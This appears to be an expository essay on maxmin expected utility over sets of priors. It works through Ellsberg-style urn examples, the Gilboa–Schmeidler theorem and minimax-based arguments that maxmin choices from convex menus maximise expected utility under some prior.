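# Maxmin decision rules over sets of priors and their reduction to expected utility

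## Expected utility, ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard rule, maximising expected utility, assigns a probability to each way the world might be and selects the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The maxmin rule is an alternative for cases in which the chooser cannot settle on the probabilities. It uses a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and selects the option for which this minimum is highest. Statisticians call it Gamma-maximin and economists call it maxmin expected utility. The two rules select the same option in some problems, and decision theorists disagree about how much this means.

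Some vocabulary comes first. A state is one way the relevant facts might be. An option (economists say "act") has an outcome in every state, and the menu is the list of options open to the chooser. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. A prior is a single probability distribution over the states, held before the evidence comes in. The expected utility of an option $f$ under a prior $p$ is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

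$$E_p[f] = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The lecture slides *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) give a small medical example. Two treatments for a disease work better or worse depending on the patient's blood group, and the frequencies of the groups come from a sample of eight people.

| | A | B | AB | O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
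| Prior | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |

If the entries for the treatments are chances of a cure, and a cure is worth 1 and no cure 0, then treatment 1 has an expected utility of 3.6/8, or 0.45, and treatment 2 has 3.7/8, or about 0.46. An expected-utility maximiser therefore chooses treatment 2.

Suppose the laboratory used a cheaper test that cannot distinguish group A from group B. The sample then shows that A and B together have probability 5/8, but not how that probability is divided between them. If $a$ is the probability of group A, treatment 1 is worth $0.4875 - 0.1a$ and treatment 2 is worth $0.425 + 0.1a$, where $a$ could be anything from 0 to 5/8. Treatment 1 is better if $a$ is below 5/16 and worse if it is above. The doctor now faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, as well as risk, where the probabilities are known. The term "ambiguity" comes from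 Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), in which ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far its sources agree.

A doctor in this position can consider every value of $a$, which gives a set of priors. The maxmin rule chooses the treatment whose lowest expected utility over this set is highest. Here treatments 1 and 2 tie, because each has a lowest expected utility of 0.425, treatment 1 when $a$ is 5/8 and treatment 2 when $a$ is 0.

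### The 49-ball urn

In Ellsberg's best-known problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one, and have the same preference for black. No prior fits both preferences, because red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Showing this conflict takes two comparisons, but *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a variant in which one choice is enough.

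The first urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, and the chooser knows nothing else about it. The experimenter will draw one ball from each urn. The chooser may bet on white, green or yellow, and wins ten dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of winning, so we can assign winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. The chooser has only these three options. Adding a fourth, in which a fair coin decides whether the bet is on green or yellow, would change the problem.

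Let $g$ be the probability of green under some prior. White is then worth 0.49, green is worth $g$ and yellow is worth $1-g$. White is not the best bet under any single prior, because either $g$ or $1-g$ is at least 0.5.

1. If white is at least as good as green, then $g \le 0.49$.
2. If white is at least as good as yellow, then $1-g \le 0.49$.
3. Adding the two lines gives $1 \le 0.98$, which is false.

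So no prior makes white the best bet. With 50 white balls, a person who gave green a probability of exactly one half would find all three bets equally good and might choose white out of indifference. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) notes that lowering the number to 49 removes this complication. Ellsberg had already remarked that many people stay with the known urn at 49 to 51.

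The maxmin rule picks white. If the set of priors contains every $g$ from 0 to 1, the floors of green and yellow are both 0, because the urn might hold no green balls or no yellow ones. The floor of white is 0.49, because its probability does not depend on $g$. The rule can still pick white when the set of priors is narrower. If $g$ runs from $l$ to $h$, green has the floor $l$ and yellow has the floor $1-h$, so the rule picks white whenever $l$ is below 0.49 and $h$ is above 0.51. A chooser who was sure that the urn held between 48 and 52 green balls would still bet on white.

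The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) relays an argument from the philosopher Katie Steele that the lack of a definite probability is part of such a person's state of belief. If the person had an ordinary prior and merely could not report it, one member of the set would be that prior, and rational choices would maximise expected utility under it. But choices of Ellsberg's kind do not maximise expected utility under any member of the set.

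Urns make it easy to agree on what the chooser knows, but the same structure arises elsewhere. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, imagine a patient with three possible procedures. One is well studied and works half the time. The other two are new, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work for this patient. The new procedures correspond to green and yellow. A patient who prefers the established procedure to each of the new ones is averse to ambiguity. If the patient still preferred it at a success rate of 49 per cent, no prior could account for the choice.

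### Convex sets and convex hulls

The sets of priors so far have been intervals, but they need not be. Suppose a reliable informant says that the second urn came from one of two suppliers, one of whom packs 30 green balls and the other 70. The set of priors might then have two members, $g = 0.3$ and $g = 0.7$. This set is not convex, because a convex set contains every weighted average $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$ of any two members $p$ and $q$, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The convex hull of a set adds any missing averages, which here are all the values between 0.3 and 0.7.

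Moving from a set to its hull looks like a real change of opinion. It adds $g = 0.5$, which neither supplier would produce. Yet no option's floor moves, and the reason is that expected utility is linear in the prior:

$$E_{\lambda p + (1-\lambda)q}[f] = \lambda E_p[f] + (1-\lambda)E_q[f]$$

Taking the convex hull of a set of priors leaves every option's floor unchanged. An option's expected utility under each added prior is an average of its expected utilities under the original priors, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The floor cannot rise either, because the original priors remain in the set. Green, for example, has a floor of 0.3 over both the two suppliers and the whole interval. Adding boundary points to make the set closed also leaves the floor unchanged. If the set contained every $g$ strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected utility of a bet on green would get arbitrarily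 close to 0.3 without reaching it, and closing the set would make 0.3 the minimum.

Halpern and Pucella's *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* gives the general result that two sets of priors with the same closed convex hull have the same lowest expectation for any quantity. The maxmin problem in a financial model from *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) is an example. It guards against the worst of a range of shocks, so each prior puts all its probability on a single shock. Adding every other probability distribution over those shocks doesn't change the problem, because the minimum still occurs at the single-shock priors.

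The added priors make no difference to the maxmin rule, but they matter for other purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two priors, one assigning each of two events a probability of 1/3 and the other assigning each 2/3. Both treat the events as independent. Their equal-weight average assigns each event 1/2 but assigns 5/18 to both events occurring, where independence would require 1/4. Someone who is certain that the events are independent, and unsure only how likely they are, has good reason to leave the average out of a description of their beliefs.

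Halpern shows in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that exactly one closed convex set of priors produces a given system of floors, and that it is the largest set that does. It consists of every prior under which no option's expected utility falls below its floor. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a set of this kind a credal set, and *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) reserves the term for the closed convex sets that correspond one to one with systems of floors.

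### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Nothing so far explains why anyone should judge options by their lowest expected utility across the priors. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler used the same approach as earlier expected utility theorists. They set conditions on a person's preferences between options and proved that anyone who meets them behaves as a maxmin chooser with some utility function and some set of priors.

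Their options, like the treatments above, are functions from states to lotteries with known odds. In each blood group, a treatment has a stated chance of a cure. Mixing two options half and half means averaging their odds state by state. Most of the conditions are common to other theories of choice. Preferences are complete and transitive, and they are continuous, so no option is infinitely better than another. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent among all options. Two further conditions distinguish this theory from the others.

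Certainty independence concerns mixtures with a constant option, one that has the same outcome (or the same lottery) in every state. Under this axiom, $f$ is better than $g$ exactly when a mixture of $f$ with a constant option is better than a mixture of $g$ with the same option in the same proportion. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this stronger axiom ignores hedging, which the example of the doctor with the cheap test illustrates. Treatments 1 and 2 tie at a floor of 0.425. Mixing each half and half with a constant 0.4 chance of a cure moves both floors to 0.4125, so they still tie. Mixing each half and half with treatment 2 instead leaves treatment 2 unchanged, with its floor of 0.425. But the mixture of treatments 1 and 2 cures 45 per cent of patients in both group A and group B, so the unknown division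 between those groups no longer matters, and its expected utility is about 0.456 under every prior in the set. The maxmin rule therefore ranks this mixture above treatment 2, whereas the full independence axiom would require the doctor to be indifferent between them.

Uncertainty aversion, the other condition, requires that if a person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies this trivially, being indifferent between the mixture and either option. A maxmin chooser may strictly prefer the mixture, as the doctor does, because one option may do well in a state where the other does badly, so mixing them provides a hedge.

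Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed and convex set of priors $C$ such that, for all options $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\,dP$$

where $f \succsim g$ means that the person likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. When $C$ has a single member the formula is ordinary expected utility.

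In outline, the proof starts with constant options, where certainty independence amounts to the usual independence axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields $u$. Every other option is as good as some constant one, and its score is the utility of that constant option. By certainty independence, adding the same sure amount of utility in every state raises the score by that amount, and multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores. For each option, Gilboa and Schmeidler then use a separating-hyperplane argument to find a prior under which that option's expected utility equals its score and every other option's expected utility is at least its own score. The closed convex hull of these priors is $C$.

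The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and $C$ is unique among closed convex sets. If two such sets differ, one contains a prior outside the other, and a hyperplane separating that prior from the other set corresponds to an option with different floors over the two sets. The restriction to closed convex sets is needed because preferences determine only the floors, and a set gives every option the same floor as its closed convex hull does. For example, a person who takes only the two suppliers seriously ranks all options the same way as a person who takes every mixture of them seriously.

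The set $C$ also need not contain everything the person thinks possible. Ellsberg thought it a mistake to look only at the worst case, since that would "ignore entirely those probability judgments for which there is evidence". His rule gives weight $\rho$ to an option's expected utility under a best estimate and weight $1-\rho$ to its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, this is also a maxmin rule, over a smaller set in which each prior has moved a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the best estimate. In the 49-ball problem, with a best estimate of one half and every composition considered reasonable, the probabilities in the smaller set range from $\rho/2$ to $1-\rho/2$, and white remains the choice until $\rho$ passes 0.98.

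Gilboa and Schmeidler also interpret $C$ as the set of distributions that might govern a statistical problem. The theorem is then relevant to the minimax criterion of Abraham Wald, who thought it reasonable to minimise the greatest expected loss when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. The rule is attractive under this interpretation because it guarantees that, whichever distribution in $C$ is the true one, the chosen option's expected utility will be at least its minimum over $C$.

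How much the maxmin rule adds to expected utility depends first on whether a maxmin chooser selects from a given menu what some expected-utility maximiser would select. This is not the case when the menu contains only the three separate bets white, green and yellow, but it may be for other menus. Where the choices do match, it also depends on whether the protection against the worst case is anything more than the choice of a particular prior.

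## Why a maxmin choice can be an expected-utility choice

In the 49-ball problem, where the menu contains only three separate bets, betting on white doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior. If the chooser can also mix the bets in known proportions, the maxmin choice is no longer white, and the new choice maximises expected utility under a prior in the set. More generally, with finitely many states, every maxmin choice is also an expected-utility choice if the set of priors and the menu are both convex, closed and bounded.

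### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a hedge against an urn of unknown composition: toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads, on yellow if it lands tails. If the ball is green, the chooser wins when the coin has landed heads. If it is yellow, the chooser wins when the coin has landed tails. The probability of winning is one half either way, and as Kuzmics and colleagues note, that is better than white's 0.49 whatever the urn contains. (This treats the odds of winning in each state as all that matters about the coin, which not everyone accepts.)

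To find the new maxmin choice, let the chooser bet on white with probability $w$, on green with probability $a$ and on yellow with probability $b$, where the three add up to 1. If $g$ is the probability of green, the chance of winning is

$$0.49w + ag + b(1-g)$$

Suppose again that $g$ could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the urn is full of the colour the chooser is less likely to bet on, so the floor is $0.49w + \min(a,b)$. For a given $w$, the floor is highest when $a = b$, where it equals $0.5 - 0.01w$. The chooser should therefore never bet on white, and the maxmin choice is Raiffa's coin, with a floor of 0.5.

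On this menu, the best achievable expected utility under the prior $g$ is the larger of $g$ and $1-g$, because a mixture is never worth more than the best bet in it and white is never the best bet. The prior in the set that makes this maximum lowest is called the least favourable prior. Here it is $g = 0.5$, where the maximum is 0.5. The coin is also worth 0.5 under this prior, so an expected-utility maximiser with the prior $g = 0.5$ could also have chosen the coin.

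The least favourable prior need not be an even split. If the chooser knew that $g$ lay between 0.2 and 0.45, yellow would be worth at least 0.55, and the least favourable prior would be $g = 0.45$. The maxmin choice would then be yellow, without a coin toss.

### The minimax theorem

In the urn with the coin, the highest floor on the menu and the best achievable value under the least favourable prior are the same number. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which this always happens. Let $C$ be the set of priors and $M$ the menu, and write each option as the list of its utilities in the finitely many states. If $C$ and $M$ are both convex and compact (which here means closed and bounded), then

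$$\max_{f \in M}\ \min_{p \in C}\ E_p[f] \;=\; \min_{p \in C}\ \max_{f \in M}\ E_p[f]$$

The left side is the highest floor, and the right side is the highest expected utility achievable under the least favourable prior. Statisticians usually minimise losses instead of maximising utility, so they swap the maxima and minima and call the rules minimax.

For any sets, the left side is at most the right. An option's floor is at most its expected utility under each prior in $C$, which is at most the highest expected utility any option has under that prior. The left side can be strictly smaller, as it is with only the three bets, where the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.5.

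A geometric argument shows why convexity makes the two sides equal. Call the right side $V$, and suppose first that $C$ is the convex hull of finitely many priors $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under these priors. Since $M$ is convex, so is the set of plotted points. An option has a floor of at least $V$ exactly when every coordinate of its point is at least $V$. Suppose there is no such option. Then the set of plotted points and the region where every coordinate is at least $V$ are disjoint convex sets, so a hyperplane separates them. This gives weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ for which the weighted sum of the coordinates is lower at every plotted point than anywhere in the region.

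None of these weights can be negative, because the weighted sum would then have no lower limit in the region. We can therefore scale them to add up to 1, and the lowest weighted sum in the region is then exactly $V$. So for every option $f$ on the menu,

$$\lambda_1 E_{p_1}[f] + \dots + \lambda_n E_{p_n}[f] < V$$

Expected utility is linear in the prior, so the left side is the expected utility of $f$ under the averaged prior $\lambda_1 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_n p_n$. This prior belongs to $C$ because $C$ is convex, and no option reaches $V$ under it. This contradicts the fact that $V$ is the lowest value that the best option takes under any prior in $C$, so some option has a floor of $V$. A limiting argument extends the proof to sets of priors with infinitely many corners.

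In the urn problem, we can plot each option by its chance of winning if the urn is all green and its chance of winning if the urn is all yellow. White is the point (0.49, 0.49), green is (1, 0) and yellow is (0, 1). The target, (0.5, 0.5), is halfway between green and yellow. A chooser restricted to the three options can't reach it, but tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between green and yellow does.

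Given the theorem, the reduction to expected utility takes only a few lines.

1. Let $f^*$ be a maxmin option. Its floor is $V$, so $E_p[f^*] \ge V$ for every prior $p$ in $C$.
2. Let $p^*$ be a least favourable prior. The best achievable expected utility under it is $V$, so $E_{p^*}[f] \le V$ for every option $f$ in $M$.
3. Taking $p = p^*$ in line 1 gives $E_{p^*}[f^*] \ge V$, and taking $f = f^*$ in line 2 gives $E_{p^*}[f^*] \le V$. Hence $E_{p^*}[f^*] = V$.
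4. By line 2 no option is worth more than $V$ under $p^*$. So $f^*$ maximises expected utility under $p^*$.

The doctor with the cheap blood test is an example. If the doctor can assign the two treatments at random, the maxmin choice is to give each with probability 1/2. This choice also maximizes expected utility under the least favourable prior, which gives group A a probability of 5/16 and so makes the two treatments equally good.

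The argument shows that a maxmin option is best under the least favourable prior. Delatte (2026), in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, gives a version of it for a wide class of statistical problems, and warns that an option can be best under that prior without being a maxmin option. For example, betting on green is worth 0.5 under $g = 0.5$, the same as the coin, but its lowest expected utility over the set of priors is 0. Someone who maximises expected utility under the least favourable prior may therefore bet on green, on yellow or on the coin. If only one option is best under that prior, the two rules must agree.

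### Convex beliefs and convex menus

The proof uses convexity twice. The plotted points form a convex set because the menu is convex, and the averaged prior belongs to the set of priors because that set is convex. The example of the informant's two suppliers, one of whom packs 30 green balls and the other 70, shows what happens when either condition is missing. The known urn again holds 49 white balls.

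| Set of priors | Menu | Maxmin choice | Floor | Prior in the set that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $g = 0.3$ and $g = 0.7$ | three bets | white | 0.49 | none |
| all $g$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | three bets | white | 0.49 | none |
| $g = 0.3$ and $g = 0.7$ | three bets and all mixtures | coin | 0.5 | none |
| all $g$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | three bets and all mixtures | coin | 0.5 | $g = 0.5$ |

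With two priors and no mixtures, the chooser bets on white, although yellow wins with probability 0.7 if the first supplier packed the urn and green wins with probability 0.7 if the second did. Adding the averages of the two priors changes neither the minimum expected utility of each bet nor the choice, and white is still not the best bet under any prior in the set. Adding mixtures to the menu without adding averages to the set of priors changes the choice to a coin toss between yellow and green. The toss is worth 0.5 under each supplier, while betting on the more likely colour is worth 0.7.

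If the known urn held 60 white balls, white would still be the maxmin choice and would still be best under neither supplier. But it would be the best bet for every $g$ from 0.4 to 0.6, and these values are all in the convex hull, so averaging the priors would be enough without a coin toss. A pure menu therefore breaks the reduction only when a mixture would beat the safe option under every prior in the set, as with 49 white balls.

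Assuming that the set of priors is convex doesn't affect a maxmin chooser's decisions, because adding mixtures of priors leaves each option's minimum expected utility unchanged. The added priors also have a natural meaning. For example, a chooser who thinks the two suppliers equally likely gives green a probability of 0.5. Assuming that the menu is convex is more substantial, because it gives the chooser more options.

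Levi calls an option E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one prior in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues compare E-admissibility with the maxmin rule in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their example, the first of two states has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe option pays 0.4 in both. The safe option is the only maxmin choice, and also the only one of the three that is not E-admissible.

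Pairwise comparisons with the two risky options would not have revealed the problem, because neither is better than 0.4 under every prior. An even mixture of them is better, since it is worth 0.5 under every prior. Suppose the menu and the set of priors are both closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an option is then best under no prior in the set, some other option on the menu is better under every prior in the set.

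This follows from the minimax theorem, applied to the difference in expected utility between each option and the one in question. Suppose an option is E-inadmissible, so that under each prior in the set some rival has higher expected utility. By the theorem, a single rival then has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Because the set is closed, it contains a prior at which this rival does worst, and even there the rival beats the original option. The rival's minimum expected utility is therefore higher, so the original option is not a maxmin choice. Thus maxmin choices from convex menus are E-admissible, and anyone can reject an E-inadmissible option from such a menu without losing expected utility under any prior in the set.

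### Wald's complete class theorem

Statisticians knew a related result, which does not involve a set of priors, long before anyone axiomatised maxmin preferences. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied procedures for making decisions from data. Each procedure has a risk, meaning its expected loss, at each possible value of the unknown parameter. Wald considered the class of all procedures that minimise average risk under some prior. Under weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class, some procedure inside it has risk no higher at any value of the parameter. A statistician therefore loses nothing by choosing only from this class, which Wald called essentially complete.

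In 1984 the game theorist David Pearce proved a closely related result for finite games. Translated into decision problems, the result is that if an option doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior, some mixture of other options beats it in every state. White is such an option, and Raiffa's coin is the mixture that beats it.

The minimax argument behind the reduction finds a prior in the chooser's own set, whereas the results of Wald and Pearce allow any prior. Suppose the chooser is sure that $g$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. Betting on yellow is undominated, since it wins for certain if the ball is yellow, and it is the best bet under some priors. But those priors all put $g$ at 0.5 or lower, outside the chooser's set, and the maxmin rule would choose green. By itself, then, Wald's theorem guarantees only that a maxmin choice is best under some prior, which the chooser may have ruled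 out.

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show how to derive one result from the other. They treat each prior in the chooser's set as a state, so an option's payoff in that state is its expected utility under that prior. Beating an option in every state then means beating it under every prior in the set. If nothing on a convex menu beats an option in this way, the theorem gives a probability distribution over the priors under which that option is best. Averaging the priors with these probabilities gives a single prior in the closed convex hull of the set, just as equal odds on the two suppliers gave $g = 0.5$.

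The same argument applies to minimax regret and to any other rule that never picks an option when another is better under every prior in the set. On a convex menu, these rules may select different options, but every option they select is E-admissible.

### Kuzmics's argument

Economists usually take choices like the bet on white as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who can randomise would never make such choices. "Knightian uncertainty" is another name for ambiguity. The University of Graz's publications page for Kuzmics lists an April 2013 version titled *A rational ambiguity averse person will never display her ambiguity aversion*.

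If a choice is best under no prior, then by the theorem of Wald and Pearce, some mixture of options is better in every state. Suppose a chooser dislikes ambiguity but has monotone preferences, meaning they never pick an option when another on the menu is better in every state. If they can randomise and stick to the result, the mixture is on the menu, so they won't make the original choice. Whatever they pick is therefore best under some prior. Kuzmics calls a person who follows Wald's approach a "Waldian", and concludes that such a person "always chooses as if she was a subjective expected utility maximizer". This includes a person who uses Wald's minimax rule.

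The argument assumes little about ambiguity aversion beyond monotonicity. Greinecker and Kuzmics list several models that satisfy it, including the maxmin model and the smooth ambiguity model, which averages over the priors but gives extra weight to the bad ones. A few models violate monotonicity because in them it matters whether the coin lands before or after the uncertainty about the state resolves. They reply that these models have played no part in finance and "lack normative appeal", but that will not satisfy someone who thinks the order does matter.

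The inference is valid for monotone preferences, so the assumption to question is what the menu contains. Most theories of ambiguity aversion describe preferences over options without specifying whether a private coin toss counts as one. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the result depends entirely on whether the hedge is itself an option. A monotone chooser can bet on white if the hedge is not on the menu, but not if it is. Someone who only owns a coin falls between these two cases. Once the coin has landed heads, the choice is again between white and green, and a maxmin chooser who is free to reconsider will go back to white. The hedge therefore works only for someone who can commit to it, for example by asking the experimenter to toss the coin and place the bet.

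Even with commitment, the conclusion covers only what the person picks from a menu, and not how the person ranks the options on it.

### Convex menus without a coin

Many menus are convex even without randomisation, so the reduction can apply even though most people do not toss coins over important decisions. When the choice is a quantity, such as how much to invest, a person can choose an amount between two options instead of randomising over them. If utility is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before, the amount in between is at least as good as randomising.

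Suppose the chooser has one dollar to divide between green and yellow and gets back whatever is on the colour drawn. If utility is the square root of money and $x$ is the share on green, the expected utility is

$$g\sqrt{x} + (1-g)\sqrt{1-x}$$

With every $g$ possible, the floor is the smaller of the two square roots, which is highest, at about 0.71, with an equal split. For a given prior, the best split achieves $\sqrt{g^2 + (1-g)^2}$, which is lowest at $g = 0.5$, where it is also about 0.71. So the equal split is the maxmin choice and, like the coin, is best under the least favourable prior. Here it is the only best choice under that prior, so the maxmin rule and expected utility with that prior select exactly the same split. Tossing a coin to decide where to put the whole dollar would give an expected utility of only 0.5.

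Delatte explains that when losses are convex (the counterpart of concave utility), replacing a random action by its average never raises the expected loss under any prior, so the statistician can ignore randomised rules. In Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, the general version of the Wald and Pearce result holds if a point between two options is never worse than the worse of them and some continuity is assumed, so here too expected utility need not be linear in the options.

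Concave utility can also make a safe option optimal on a menu with no mixtures. Battigalli and colleagues consider a choice between a dollar in one state, a dollar in the other state and a third of a dollar for sure. A person who maximizes expected money never finds the sure amount best, because one of the gambles always has an expected value of at least half a dollar. If the utility of $c$ dollars is $c^{1/\theta}$, a larger $\theta$ means more risk aversion, and the sure amount becomes best under even odds once $\theta$ reaches $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58. An observer who did not know the person's utility function could mistake this risk aversion for ambiguity aversion. The 49-ball problem avoids this confusion because it has only two outcomes, so the curvature of utility makes no difference.

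Greinecker and Kuzmics apply the idea to financial markets, where economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why so many people own no shares. In their simplest case, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit. If the trader's probabilities for the high value run from 1/4 to 3/4, the asset's expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A maxmin trader who sees a price in that range does not trade, because either buying or selling could lose money on average. An expected-utility trader stays out only if the price equals the asset's expected value.

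Now suppose the trader submits a limit order before seeing the price, fixing how much to buy or sell at each price. The price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. One possible order stays out of the market between −0.5 and 0.5, while another buys at every price below 0 and sells at every price above it. The second order buys more at low prices and sells more at high ones. The extra purchases and sales are equally likely, so the asset's unknown value cancels out, and the second order gains 0.125 more on average whatever that value is. A maxmin trader will therefore not choose the first order. The random price hedges against the unknown value, as the coin toss does in Raiffa's argument.

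Greinecker and Kuzmics prove this for risk-averse traders who face ambiguity about the joint behaviour of prices and values. If a mixture of limit orders beats a given order, then a single order beats it too, provided that utility is concave or that no individual price has positive probability. Every order that a maxmin trader chooses then maximizes expected utility under some prior in the closed convex hull of the trader's set of priors. They infer that ambiguity aversion adds nothing to what expected utility can explain about such orders. This inference depends on traders committing in advance. A trader who checks the price before deciding faces a different menu each time and may well stay out.

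### Infinite problems

The proof assumed finitely many states and closed, bounded sets of priors. Schervish and colleagues give a simple example in which the result fails because the set is not closed. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another pays 0.4 for sure, and the probability of the first state is more than 0.4 and at most 0.75. The risky option has higher expected utility under every prior in the set, so none supports choosing the safe one. Yet the greatest lower bound on the risky option's expected utility is also 0.4, so the maxmin rule treats the two options as equally good. Closing the set fixes this by adding the prior that gives the first state a probability of exactly 0.4, under which the safe option is also optimal.

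With infinitely many states, the two sides of the minimax equation can differ by as much as the payoffs allow. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, give an example from the statistician Thomas Ferguson. The state is a whole number, and the chooser names a whole number, receiving 1 if theirs is larger, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if the two are equal. However the chooser randomises, a high enough state makes losing almost certain, so every option has a floor of −1. But under any given prior, the chooser can name a number high enough to make winning almost certain, so their expected payoff can be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

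Both the equation and the reduction to expected utility fail here. Naming the number 1 has the same minimum expected utility as every other choice, so the maxmin rule permits it. But it can at most tie, so under every prior its expected utility is at most 0, and naming a large enough number is better.

Mathematicians have repaired the theorem by allowing priors that are only finitely additive. An ordinary prior over the whole numbers must give some of them positive probability, because their probabilities must add up to 1. A finitely additive prior need not obey this rule for infinite sums, so it can give each number probability zero and still give probability 1 to all of them together. Duanmu and colleagues show that the minimax equation holds for any problem with bounded risks if such priors are allowed. In the number game, any number the chooser names is certain to lose under such a prior.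 All the options are then equally bad, so naming 1 is trivially a best choice.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, allow the chooser's lotteries to be finitely additive too. They prove that every problem with losses bounded below then has a minimax rule and a least favourable prior, and that every minimax rule is best under that prior. In the number game, the chooser can now use a lottery that gives each number a probability of zero, although nobody could actually run one. This lottery wins with probability 1 against any particular state, so its floor is 1 and naming the number 1 is no longer a maxmin choice. Under both repairs, the maxmin choice is still an expected-utility choice, but the value of the game depends on who can use the idealised probabilities.

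In a more familiar problem, the equation holds but there is no least favourable prior. A statistician observes one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must estimate its mean, which can be any real number. Estimating the mean by the observation gives an expected squared error of 1 whatever the mean is, and no other rule has a lower worst case. If the prior for the mean is a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the lowest achievable expected squared error is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. This approaches 1 as $\tau^2$ grows but never reaches it, so under each of these priors some other estimate has a slightly lower expected error. Delatte shows that a least favourable prior exists if the spread of the priors is limited, for example by a bound on the average squared value of the mean.

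## Why maxmin preferences are not expected-utility preferences

When the menu and the set of priors are both convex, the maxmin choice maximises expected utility under some prior in the set, but which prior depends on the menu. An expected-utility maximiser uses the same prior for every menu, so someone whose choices each maximise expected utility under some prior may still not be an expected-utility maximiser.

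### Two choices that no single prior fits

Let $E$ be an event whose probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on $E$ pays 1 if $E$ happens and 0 if it does not, and a bet against $E$ pays 1 if it does not and 0 if it does. These payoffs are utilities, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

Suppose $P(E)$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the set of priors, and a bet yields utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Offered a sure 0.4 or a bet on $E$, a maxmin chooser takes the sure 0.4, because the bet's lowest expected utility is 0.3. This choice maximises expected utility only if $P(E)$ is at most 0.4. A bet against $E$ also has a lowest expected utility of 0.3, so the chooser again prefers the sure 0.4, which maximises expected utility only if $P(E)$ is at least 0.6. No prior meets both conditions, so an expected-utility maximiser could not make both choices.

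Allowing randomisation doesn't change either choice. If the chooser takes the bet with probability $\lambda$ and the sure amount otherwise, the minimum expected utility is $0.4 - 0.1\lambda$, which is highest when $\lambda$ is 0. The choice from each menu therefore still maximises expected utility under some prior, but the prior differs between the menus.

| Menu, including all mixtures | Maxmin choice | Floor | Values of $P(E)$ that make it best |
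| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sure 0.4, bet on $E$ | sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| sure 0.4, bet against $E$ | sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| sure 0.4, both bets | fair coin between the bets | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The conflict also appears in the values the chooser places on the bets. For someone with a single prior, the two bets are worth $P(E)$ and $1-P(E)$, which add up to 1. A maxmin chooser would swap either bet for any sure amount above 0.3, so the values add up to 0.6. The shortfall of 0.4 is the width of the interval of probabilities. An observer might not notice this from a few choices. For example, if the sure amount were 0.6, the chooser would take it from both menus, but so would anyone with a single prior that gives $E$ a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

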